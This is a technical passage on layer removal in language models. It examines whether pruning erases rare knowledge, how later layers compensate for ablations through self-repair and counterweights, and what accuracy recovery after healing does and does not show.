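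The models answered questions from memory. PopQA has about 14,000 questions drawn from the database Wikidata, which Wu and colleagues split into thirds (head, middle and tail) by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Head-to-Tail has 18,171 questions on films, books, academic publications and general subjects, grouped by measures such as page traffic and ratings. A response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere.

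Before compression, Llama answered 26.0 percent of the PopQA questions correctly. Its accuracy was about 30 points higher on the head group than on the others. To account for such gaps, Wu and colleagues divided each group's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before. The table counts outcomes for each benchmark across 105 combinations of model and compression setting.

| Outcome | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
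|---|---|---|
| Tail kept a larger share of its accuracy than head | 104 | 82 |
| Tail kept a larger share than the model overall | 104 | 93 |
| Head kept a smaller share than the model overall | 92 | 49 |
| Head lost a larger share of its previously right answers than tail | 93 | 48 |

The only exception in the first row for PopQA was a quantized Qwen, so the tail came out ahead in all 30 combinations that removed whole layers. Under ShortGPT's rule, the gap was widest with 10 to 15 percent of the layers removed, reaching 42.4 percentage points in Llama, 44.6 in Qwen and 52.7 in Gemma. On Head-to-Tail, the largest gaps were about half that size, and the gap was reversed in several settings of the other layer-removal method.

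Wu and colleagues conclude that compression does not systematically erase little-known facts faster than well-known ones. Well-known facts remained the most accurate group in most settings where the model had not collapsed, but on PopQA they usually lost a larger share of their accuracy than little-known facts did. The 105 combinations reuse three models and the same questions, so they are not independent trials, but the PopQA result is too consistent to be an accident of one setting.

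The removed layers also mattered for common facts. After ShortGPT's rule removed 5 percent of Llama's layers, the model got 35.0 percent of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. The figure was 19.1 percent for the tail and 38 to 40 percent for the two more popular groups. (The paper's formula divides by all the questions in a group, but a model that starts with 26 percent right can't lose 35 percent of all questions, so the figures must be shares of the right answers.) Much of the damage to a model like this shows up when it has to recall popular facts without a list of options, so there is less need to explain the damage by a loss of rare knowledge.

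Low confidence would be a poor signal for finding the answers that the shortened Llama newly got wrong. Its median confidence in those answers, after adjustment to match observed accuracy, was 0.46 for tail facts and 0.51 for head facts.

### Points, proportions and guesses

In this invented example, removing a layer lowers accuracy on both well-known and little-known facts. Which group loses more can depend on how the loss is measured. The last column assumes that guessing alone would score 5 percent in either group.

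| Facts | Intact | Shortened | Points lost | Share lost | Share lost, after subtracting guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 60% | 51% | 9 | 15% | 16% |
| Little-known | 10% | 6% | 4 | 40% | 80% |

Accuracy falls by more percentage points on the well-known facts, but by a larger proportion on the little-known ones. The drop in points, weighted by how often users ask each kind of question, is better for estimating how many extra wrong answers they will see. The proportional drop is closer to what the hypothesis describes, which is the fraction of the model's rare knowledge that depended on the layer.

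A group that starts at 10 percent can lose no more than 10 points, so under heavy damage the head almost has to lose more points. This floor can't explain the PopQA result, which is measured in proportions. Because the head starts higher, its larger proportional loss is also a larger loss in points. The floor does affect the strongest settings, where every group approaches zero and the gap between them is not very informative.

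Guessing is a more serious problem for PopQA. A model may correctly answer which country a small village is in, even if the village never appeared in its training data, because the name looks Polish. Removing a layer could erase stored facts about a village without affecting the model's ability to recognize Polish-looking names. Suppose removal lowers accuracy from 16 to 12 percent on the tail and from 46 to 30 percent on the head. The tail appears to keep 75 percent of its accuracy and the head 65 percent. But if correct guesses account for 8 points in each group both before and after removal, the remaining accuracy falls from 8 to 4 points on the tail and from 38 to 22 on the head. The tail has then kept 50 percent, which is less than the head's 58 percent.

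New right answers raise the retained share as well:

share retained = 1 − (right answers lost / right answers before) + (right answers gained / right answers before)

A model might be tested on 1,000 tail questions and 1,000 head questions before and after layers are removed. If it starts with 100 right answers on the tail, loses 40 of them and gains 25 new ones, it retains 85 percent of its accuracy. If it starts with 600 on the head, loses 180 and gains 30, it retains 75 percent. The model then retains more of its accuracy on the tail, even though it loses a larger share of its original right answers there, 40 percent against 30. Something like this must have happened on Head-to-Tail, because models retained a larger share of their accuracy on the tail in 82 combinations but lost a larger share of their original right answers on the head in only 48.

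Removing layers adds no facts to a model, so the gains have to come from lucky guesses, changes in wording, or knowledge that the intact model had but failed to express. Accepting any text that contains the answer makes lucky gains easier, since a rambling answer may list several countries. The loss rate excludes gains, but it still counts lost answers that the intact model got right by luck, and those are easily lost. Wu and colleagues found larger head losses on PopQA by this measure too, in 93 combinations, so gains alone don't explain that result.

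### How far the hypothesis holds for layer removal

For facts about rare entities, the hypothesis has little support. The direct evidence points against it on PopQA and is mixed on Head-to-Tail, though neither benchmark is conclusive because some tail answers can be guessed. For rare tokens, the hypothesis is plausible but largely untested. Rare words seem to emerge in deeper layers and need more computation, but none of the studies that found this removed whole layers and compared the loss on rare and common tokens. A flat benchmark score is therefore not evidence that removing a particular layer damaged the handling of rare words or facts, which would have to be measured directly.

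### A test stratified by frequency

The test has to sort items by rarity before removing any layer. PopQA's page views measure what people look up, which may differ from what appeared in the model's training data. Where that data is open, counting mentions is better. *LMEnt* (2025) retrieves the training passages that mention an entity, and generally finds more of them than a string search for the name. It also reports that 99.7 percent of the entities in Wikipedia fall outside the most-linked group. Splitting a benchmark into equal thirds by rarity is convenient for comparison but doesn't reflect the real proportions of common and rare entities.

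The next step is to check the intact model's recall, because popularity doesn't affect every model in the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, measured as the number of Wikidata statements about them. DeepSeek V3.2's recall (the share of reference facts it produced) rose from 0.354 in the least popular group to 0.472 in the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 0.09 in every group. A model that recalls so little has hardly any knowledge of little-known facts to lose when layers are removed.

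Questions in the rare and common groups should cover the same kinds of fact and have answers of similar length and token frequency. Otherwise, a difference between questions about birthplaces and questions about film directors could be mistaken for a difference between well-known and little-known entities. Some questions should pair a little-known entity with an answer made of common tokens, and others a well-known entity with a rare answer, so that the effects of the two kinds of rarity can be separated.

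The experimenter can estimate how often the model guesses correctly from a name by asking the same questions about invented entities with similar names. If the model places most invented Polish-looking villages in Poland, a correct answer about a real one is little evidence that the model has stored the fact. The experimenter can put questions that are easy to guess in a separate group or subtract the estimated guessing score as in the table above.

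Tail groups also need more questions. Suppose the invented accuracies above come from 200 questions per group. The model loses 24 right answers and gains 6 on the well-known facts, and loses 12 and gains 4 on the little-known ones. The retained shares are then 85 and 60 percent, with standard errors of about 4 and 16 points. The 25-point gap is about one and a half standard errors from zero. Measuring the retained share for little-known facts as precisely as the one for well-known facts would take about 14 times as many questions.

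For rare tokens, the experimenter can run the original model and the one with layers removed on ordinary text that neither has seen, group positions by the frequency of the true next token, and average the change in loss within each group. The experimenter should also compare the true token's probability with those of other tokens of about the same frequency. If the loss on rare tokens rises but the true token still ranks first among tokens of similar frequency, the removal has probably shifted the model's predictions toward common tokens without erasing the information it uses to predict the rare one.

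Removing a layer may hurt rare items more than common ones simply because the intact model had smaller margins on them. One way to control for this is to compare rare and common items on which the intact model had similar margins. Another is to remove a different layer that does about the same damage to common items. If both removals hurt rare items equally, there is no evidence that either layer has a special role in handling them.

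### Calibration text with rare items

Rare material can also be too scarce earlier, in the calibration text used to choose which layers to remove. Suppose layer A has a Block Influence of 0.05 at common tokens and 0.50 at rare ones, and layer B has 0.06 at all tokens. If 1 percent of the calibration tokens are rare, A averages 0.0545, so ShortGPT's rule removes it first. If 10 percent are rare, A averages 0.095 and the rule removes B first.

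Small calibration sets contain few rare items. Wu and colleagues ranked layers by ShortGPT's rule on 32 passages of 512 tokens from C4, 16,384 tokens in total. An entity that appears once in a million tokens would have less than a 2 percent chance of appearing in a sample that size. *Mini-GPTs* (2023), which removed rarely used tokens from a model's vocabulary, similarly found that it took very large calibration sets to be confident that a token was not needed.

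Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Matters*, propose choosing passages one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most words not yet covered. With a quarter of its weights removed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 62.20 over eleven benchmarks using these passages and 61.51 using random ones. Under two quantization methods, the gains were 0.88 and 0.58 points. These gains are small, and they were measured on general benchmarks with methods that keep every layer, so they don't show that the same passages would protect rare knowledge from layer removal.

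Calibration text with many different words may also lack little-known facts, since common words can express them. An experimenter who wants to cover such facts should add passages about rare entities and rank the layers separately with and without those passages. If the two rankings lead to removing different layers, the experimenter should run the stratified test on both shortened models, using entities that appear in neither calibration set.

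## Measuring compensation by the remaining layers

Even a test that covers rare items can show no damage after a layer is removed, because the remaining layers may compensate. For example, if either of two layers, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer, the model will still answer correctly if one of them is removed but will fail if both are removed. Someone who tested the layers one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither does anything.

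### Single effects, joint effects and Shapley values

Let v be 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.

| Layers present | v |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

The single effect of A is v(A and B) − v(B only) = 0, and the single effect of B is also 0. Their joint effect is v(A and B) − v(neither) = 1. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, which here is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

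The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages what a layer adds over every order in which one could add the layers. For A, this gives

½ [v(A only) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B only)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

B also gets one half, and the two values add up to the joint effect. These values don't predict the effect of a single removal, since removing A has an effect of 0 if B is present and 1 if it isn't. Exact Shapley values for all 32 layers of a model would require testing about 4.3 billion combinations, most of which would leave the model too damaged to give useful scores. The method is practical for small groups of layers with the rest of the model intact.

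*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why single ablations miss such layers. Most ablation experiments rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, each hard enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither throw broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

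In preemption, a related case, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller writes that ablation would reveal the component that acts first but not its backup. That holds if the backup is only partial. A complete backup would leave the output unchanged, so ablation would miss both components.

These puzzles involve all-or-nothing events, but the same problem arises with effects that come in degrees, as they do in neural networks, if a later component saturates. Suppose the component's output is a logistic function of its input, which is −3 when layers A and B are both missing, and each layer adds 6 to that input. The output is 0.05 with neither layer, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with both. Removing one layer lowers the output by 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95.

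Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several causes contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The possibility of overdetermination is therefore a reason to test layers together, but it isn't evidence that a layer has a hidden role when removing it alone has no effect.

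Accuracy can also make additive effects look like overdetermination. If an answer has a margin of 2.0 and each of two removals lowers it by 1.2, either removal alone leaves the answer right, but both together make it wrong. The accuracy pattern matches the table above, even though the two margin losses add and the interaction in margins is zero. Interactions are therefore best measured in logits or margins.

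### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Measuring compensation takes three values of the right answer's logit:

- ℓ, in the intact model
- ℓ*, with the layer's output removed and the output of every later component held at its intact value
- ℓ′, with the layer's output removed and every later component free to respond

From these,

direct effect = ℓ − ℓ*

total effect = ℓ − ℓ′

self-repair = direct effect − total effect = ℓ′ − ℓ*

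Suppose ℓ is 5.0 and ℓ* is 3.0, so the direct effect is 2.0 logits. If changes in the outputs of later components then add 1.5, ℓ′ is 4.5. The total effect is 0.5, because self-repair has offset three quarters of the direct effect. If later components did worse without the layer and ℓ′ fell to 2.2, the total effect would be 2.8 and self-repair −0.8. These changes happen in a single run with the weights unchanged, unlike compensation that a model learns during healing.

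The experimenter can calculate the direct effect from the intact run alone. Before the unembedding, most models normalize the final vector by dividing it by a factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. With S fixed, each layer's update adds separately to the logits, and the direct effect of setting the update u to zero is

w · u / S

where w is the unembedding vector for the answer token, adjusted for any fixed weights in the normalization. The formula covers only what the layer writes at the position where the model predicts the answer. It gives no credit for information that the layer supplies to later layers.

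### Attention layers in factual recall

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 factual prompts included one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer (the attention part of a transformer block) with its output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation. They averaged over 15 replacement prompts and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. They also ablated the MLPs, one at a time.

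The researchers expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, since removing a layer's contribution might also disrupt later layers. But for most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20 to the leading token, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

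Late MLPs also accounted for some of the compensation. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the leading token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an ablation removed an attention layer that had been raising that logit, these MLPs lowered it less. Weaker erasure raises ℓ′ just as a new contribution would, even though no component has replaced the missing one.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would have a total effect of 0.6. At every layer past layer 13, the response was smaller than the loss on average, so ablation still lowered the logit on average.

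In the study's best-known result, the direct effect accounts for 92 percent of the variation in the response across prompts at layer 23. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the logit was restored. Almost all of the response at that layer came from weaker erasure in the MLPs. Attention contributed more to the response when earlier layers were ablated.

The early layers showed the reverse pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. Their outputs matter because later layers use them. A small direct effect, like a small total effect, therefore does not prove that a layer does nothing.

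Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still repairs itself, so dropout can't be the general cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component and so favor networks that can function without it.

### Single heads on general text

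Factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, and ablating a whole attention layer is a large disturbance. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads on general text in models including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For most of the smaller models, they used 1 million tokens of the Pile. Because a typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, many of their averages cover the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect is highest.

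Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. In an example from the paper, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits, but ablating it lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, it exceeded the direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose after ablation. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. An average such as 70 percent therefore can't be applied to an individual prediction.

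Part of the repair came from the final normalization. Ablating a head usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides it by a smaller factor S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If the right answer has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the new logit is

1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69

The logit has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.50, although no later layer has responded.

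Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication, partly because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent to keep extreme values from dominating the average. The size of this effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent of the selected tokens with resample ablation and on all of them when they set the head's output to zero.

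Rescaling restores much less of the lost margin. If the highest competing logit in the example is 8, the margin falls from 2.0 to 1.5 without rescaling and to 1.53 with it. Because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can't change which one is highest, this form of self-repair can't explain why a pruned model keeps choosing the right option on a multiple-choice test.

Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. When they ablated one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP offset at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect on over 40 percent of the selected tokens. Many of the most responsive neurons had suppressed the correct token and did so less after the ablation. Different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16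 percent of the tokens.

They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They discuss the idea that several heads can perform the same task, so a later head performs it if an earlier one hasn't. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2, but some other kinds of head don't seem to have such replacements.

### Counterweights already present in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (preprint, October 2026) that self-repair has one main explanation. They propose that some later components, which they call counterweights, already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that this opposition weakens when the signal does. On this account, the ablation doesn't bring any new component into use.

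The experiments covered four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The task was to judge whether a factual statement is true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, a "core" of one or two MLP neurons was responsible for 53 to 57 percent of the model's total effect on the verdict.

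Instead of simply deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength, which they call the dose and write as λ:

- λ = 1: the core has its normal activation for the statement.
- λ = 0: the core has the midpoint between its activations for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes true from false.
- λ = −1: the core has its activation for the partner statement.

They then measured how much 81 later "directions" contributed to the verdict at each dose. A direction here is a single neuron or another narrow channel through which an attention part or MLP writes to the residual stream. The contribution E is the drop in the verdict's margin when the direction's activation is swapped for its value on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose. A positive E supports the right verdict and a negative E opposes it. Over the range from −1 to 1, they describe it by a straight line:

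E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls, while one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

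One neuron in the last layer of Mistral has an own value of −0.393 and a γ of −0.398. The line gives these contributions:

| Dose λ | Contribution E |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.79 |
| 0 | −0.39 |
| −1 | −0.393 + 0.398 ≈ 0.01 |

Removing the core's true-or-false signal halves this neuron's push against the correct verdict, which raises its contribution by 0.40 logits. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would record 0.40 logits of self-repair, even though the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict after the ablation.

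### How far the dose evidence goes

A component that switched on only after the core's signal was nearly gone would show a flat response followed by a jump. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65 to 91 percent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model, so the response was mostly gradual.

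These results don't show that the response is exactly linear, because the new doses lie between the old ones, where any smooth curve should fit fairly well. A quadratic curve fitted the new measurements about six times better by the paper's measure of misfit, though adding curvature hardly changed the slopes. Beyond −1, the response leveled off and the straight lines no longer fit.

A straight line also doesn't show that a component opposed the verdict in the intact model. Another Mistral neuron, in layer 24, has an own value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093. Its fitted contribution is 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 at the neutral dose and 0.188 at −1. It counts as a counterweight because its slope is negative, but it contributes almost nothing until the core's signal weakens, and then it supports the right verdict. A backup that responded in proportion to the loss would behave the same way.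 The counterweight account instead describes the neuron as having two standing influences that cancel in the intact model. The dose measurements are evidence against a sudden switch, but the choice between these two descriptions is partly a choice of wording.

Evidence from the weights supports the coupling already being there. For each later direction, the researchers compared the weights that read from the residual stream with the direction in which the core writes. The more closely they aligned, the larger γ tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This calculation requires no ablation, but it can't predict the sign of γ. It also doesn't rule out a backup that detects a missing signal, because such a backup would need weights that read that signal too.

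Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the task in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. Other researchers had already mapped the attention heads involved, ten of which come after the core and could respond to it. Seven of the ten followed the straight-line rule, all as counterweights, and earlier researchers had labeled five of them as backups. The strongest counterweight by far, with a γ of −0.89, was a head already known to suppress tokens that the model is about to predict.

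The evidence is limited to one true/false task read at a single token and one naming task in a small model. The researchers also chose the 81 directions for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. They don't rule out components that switch on only after an ablation. The weakened erasure that McGrath and Rushing and their colleagues observed fits the counterweight account well. The growth of attention layer 20 in Chinchilla is harder to classify, because an increase after one full ablation doesn't show whether the layer gained a new input or lost an opposing one.

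### Ordinary ablations as uncontrolled doses

The dose view also helps explain why different ablation methods give different amounts of self-repair. If m is the midpoint of a core neuron's activations for the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being tested, then forcing the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, and the doses are:

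| Forced value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Setting this neuron to zero pushes its signal past the value it has for a false statement, so zero isn't neutral. The change produces the wrong signal on the true statement and exaggerates the correct one on the false statement.

Replacing the activation with its average gives a neutral dose here, but the dose can be large when a pair's two activations are close together and both far from the average. In the GPT-2 test, this replacement put one core head outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8 percent of pairs and the other on 40 percent. The dose from resample ablation depends on the replacement prompt. An activation from another true statement leaves the signal for a true statement nearly intact, while one from a false statement roughly reverses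 it. Some of the variation in measured self-repair may therefore come from differences in dose.

### One total effect from two mechanisms

Removing one layer can give exactly the same result whether a later layer acts as a backup or a counterweight. In both columns below, layer A adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit. In the backup column, the later layer adds 1.5 only when A is removed. In the counterweight column, it subtracts 1.5 only when A is present. The rest of the model adds 3.0 in the backup column and 4.5 in the counterweight column.

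| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 + 2.0 + 0 = 5.0 | 4.5 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 5.0 |
| A removed | 3.0 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 + 0 = 4.5 |
| Later layer removed | 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0 | 4.5 + 2.0 = 6.5 |
| Both removed | 3.0 | 4.5 |

On either account, the total effect of removing A is 0.5, although its direct effect is 2.0. If the later layer is already gone, removing A lowers the logit by 2.0. Removing only the later layer changes nothing if it is a backup, but raises the logit by 1.5 if it is a counterweight. Removing both layers lowers the logit by 2.0 with a backup and by 0.5 with a counterweight.

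Changing the strength of A can reveal a backup that switches on only when A is almost gone. At half strength, A adds 1.0 and this backup adds nothing, so the logit is 4.0, lower than after complete removal. If the response is proportional instead, a backup adds 0.75 and a counterweight subtracts 0.75, but the logit is 4.75 in both cases. Changing A's strength therefore can't distinguish a gradual backup from a counterweight, but removing only the later layer can.

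### Whether total effect is the real contribution

One could argue that a layer's contribution is its total effect. An engineer who wants a smaller model needs to know what the model will output without the layer, and that output depends on compensation by the remaining layers. Direct effect also omits what the layer supplies to later layers. The early Chinchilla layers would have scored near zero on direct effect, although the model depended heavily on them.

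This argument is right about dispensability. A layer can be dispensable even if its direct effect is large. Rushing and Nanda ask the broader question of whether a component with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, and say that its "true effect" is unclear.

The answer depends partly on the mechanism. A counterweight already opposes layer A in the intact model, so 0.5 is a fair account of what A adds to the right answer after its usual suppression. McGrath and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a later component always cancels a signal completely. Removing the signal's source then changes nothing in the output, so "contributes nothing to this output" is accurate for the intact model, although removing the source would change the output if the later component were absent. With a backup, the intact model gets 2.0 logits from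 A and nothing from the later layer. The total effect of 0.5 then describes what would happen without A, but not where the logit came from in the intact model.

A layer's total effect also depends on which other layers are present. In the example with two sufficient layers, A has a total effect of 0 before B is removed and 1 afterward. Removing both because each had a total effect of 0 would destroy the ability being tested. A claim about a layer's total effect therefore has to specify which other layers are present, and the total effects of individual layers can't be added to predict the effect of removing them together.

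A layer may also influence later layers strongly without changing the final answer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a layer's output may cause a later layer to cancel its effect, so that the total effect is zero even though both layers are active.

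### From heads and neurons to whole layers

None of these studies deleted an entire transformer block at every token position. McGrath and colleagues came closest, but they ablated attention and MLP parts separately and only at the last token, so the model kept whatever the ablated part had contributed at earlier positions. Removing a layer deletes both parts at every position, so it disturbs the model more.

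Deleting a whole block can also remove some of the compensation. In Chinchilla, the MLP in the same block as an ablated attention part could respond to the ablation. If the attention part adds 2.0 to a logit and the MLP erases 0.8 of that, the block's direct effect is 1.2. Deleting the block removes both, so the 0.8 no longer appears as self-repair. Deleting several adjacent layers can remove more of the compensation, because attention layer 20 can't compensate for layer 18 if both are gone.

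The 70 percent figure from Chinchilla therefore can't be applied to the removal of half of Llama-2-70B. If accuracy stays high after such a large cut, that result alone doesn't show whether the remaining layers are compensating, the removed block contributed little to the task, or the margins shrank without changing the top answers.

Normalization may matter more for layer removal than for resample ablation, because skipping a layer sets its update to zero. Normalization would still leave the ranking of the answers unchanged, so it can hide a loss in a single logit more easily than a loss in accuracy.

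Su and colleagues found that removing two nearby groups of layers together usually does more damage than the sum of the separate removals. This is the most relevant evidence on whether whole layers compensate for each other. Compensation would produce this pattern, but so would layers whose removal makes the rest of the model more vulnerable to further errors. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring direct effects and tracking how individual later layers respond.

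### Steps for measuring compensation

1. Choose items that the intact model answers correctly and record the margin of each answer. Calculate the layer's direct effect on the margin at the answer token, including both its attention part and its MLP.

2. Remove the layer at that position only and measure the total effect on the same items. The direct effect minus this total effect is the self-repair. Then remove the layer at every position, as pruning does, and report that total effect separately, since it also includes the loss of information from earlier tokens.

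3. Repeat the removal with the final normalization factor held at its intact value. The difference is the part of self-repair due to rescaling. For the rest, calculate the change in each later layer's direct contribution, and note whether it was positive, negative or near zero in the intact model.

4. Remove the layer together with each later layer whose contribution changed most, and also remove each of those later layers alone. Calculate the interaction in margins. A 32-layer model has only 496 pairs, so testing all of them is often feasible. For larger groups, start with the pair that has the largest interaction and add one layer at a time.

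5. Starting from a model without the whole group, restore one layer at a time. This is a form of a test that Mueller recommends, which adds a component's signal where it is missing as well as removing it where it is present. If either of two layers restores the answer on its own, each is sufficient, even though removing just one from the intact model has no effect.

6. Vary the strength of the layer. If μ is its average update, replace the update f(x) with μ + s(f(x) − μ) and test s at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A smooth change suggests a proportional response, and a fall followed by a recovery suggests a threshold. Test a full skip separately, because it also removes μ.

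7. Report the distribution across items as well as the average. Self-repair of +2 on half the items and −2 on the other half averages zero. Avoid giving self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect on items where the direct effect is close to zero, since the ratio can become extremely large.

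## Interpreting recovery after further training

Unlike self-repair, healing changes the weights, so a score measured after healing describes a different model. In the three-layer example, removing f1 leaves f0 and f2. Training turns these into altered functions g0 and g2, and the healed model computes

x(0) + g0(x(0)) + g2(x(0) + g0(x(0)))

If this model scores as well as the intact one, the remaining layers can do the task after further training. That is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show that f1 did nothing in the intact model, because g0 or g2 may have learned to do what f1 did.

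### What healing can do

Healing can repair the mismatch at the cut, relearn a function that the removed layers performed, or teach the model the format of the test. The two-number model, in which skipping layer 1 flips the answer, illustrates the difference between the first two. If layer 1 adds 2 for every input, healing only has to teach layer 0 to add the same constant, which repairs the mismatch. But if layer 1 adds 2 only when the right answer is A rather than B, adding a constant can't replace it, and layer 0 has to learn to tell the two cases apart, as layer 1 did.

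Learning the format means getting better at giving answers in the form the test requires, such as choosing one of four letters or putting the final number where the grading program reads it. This can raise a model's score even if the model is no better at working out the answer.

| What healing may have done | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the cut | Freeze the remaining layers and train only a linear map at the cut, on general text | Scores on many different tasks recover together |
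| Relearned a function | Remove each remaining layer in turn, in the pruned model before healing and again after it | A layer that mattered little for the task before healing matters a lot afterward |
| Learned the format | Train another copy on questions in the test's format, with the answers shuffled | This copy recovers about as much |

Repair and relearning overlap because a linear map can perform any linear part of the removed computation. Both probably contribute to the recovery, and the experiments can at best show which contributes more.

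### Two selection rules that converge

Gromov and colleagues argue that healing repairs damage at the cut and does not add knowledge. They compared their angular-distance rule with deepest-first removal on Llama-2-70B. Without healing, deepest-first removal did much worse. The pruned model's accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ fell quickly to near chance, and its loss rose rapidly even after small cuts. With healing, the two methods had similar accuracy and almost the same loss curves.

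If deepest-first removal had destroyed knowledge that the other rule preserved, a short training run on web text would probably not have restored it. The added matrices also had a rank of 8, so they could change each weight matrix in at most eight independent directions, which left limited room for learning the many facts an exam covers.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that most of the initial gap between the two rules was damage that brief, general training can undo. It is weaker evidence about what both pruned models lost. Both rules mostly remove deeper layers, so the two removed blocks probably shared many layers. If healing relearned the same lost function in both models, their curves would still have met. Gromov and colleagues also trained the MLPs throughout the remaining stack, not just next to the cut, and a model can relearn how to compute something without acquiring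 new facts.

One proposed form of healing would add a penalty for the squared difference between the residual stream entering the first layer after the cut and the stream that entered the same layer in the intact model. This might heal the model better, but success wouldn't show whether training had repaired the mismatch or relearned the removed block's computation. To match the original stream exactly, the layers before the cut would have to reproduce everything the block did.

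Models pruned by different layer-selection rules don't always reach similar accuracy after healing, the further training that follows layer removal. In the 2024 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by seven different rules, then trained each model with LoRA. Average accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests ranged from 30.2 to 52.7 percent, compared with about 31 percent for guessing. Their training set had 12.7 million tokens, while Gromov and colleagues used 328 million for Llama-2-70B. Hinostroza and colleagues, by contrast, found that random removal did about as well as a careful rule after healing. Whether accuracies converge evidently depends on the model, the training and the rules compared.

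### Strong recovery on multiple-choice tests

Lu and colleagues recovered much more performance when they trained the output head (the unembedding), alone or with the last few remaining layers, instead of using LoRA. The table gives averages over the same eight tests after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | What they trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
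| Intact | Nothing | 63.0% |
| Intact | Output head and last three layers | 63.4% |
| Last eight layers removed | LoRA matrices | 52.7% |
| Last eight layers removed | Output head only | 56.0% |
| Last eight layers removed | Output head and last three remaining layers | 58.1% |

The result from training only the output head is the best evidence here for repair. The removed layers were the last eight, so the head directly followed the 24 remaining layers, which kept their original weights. Training the head could therefore only improve how the model used what those layers already computed. The model still reached about 78 percent of the intact model's accuracy above chance, so much of the information these tests require is available before the last eight layers. Training three more layers raised this to 84 percent, and the extra gain could come from either repair or relearning.

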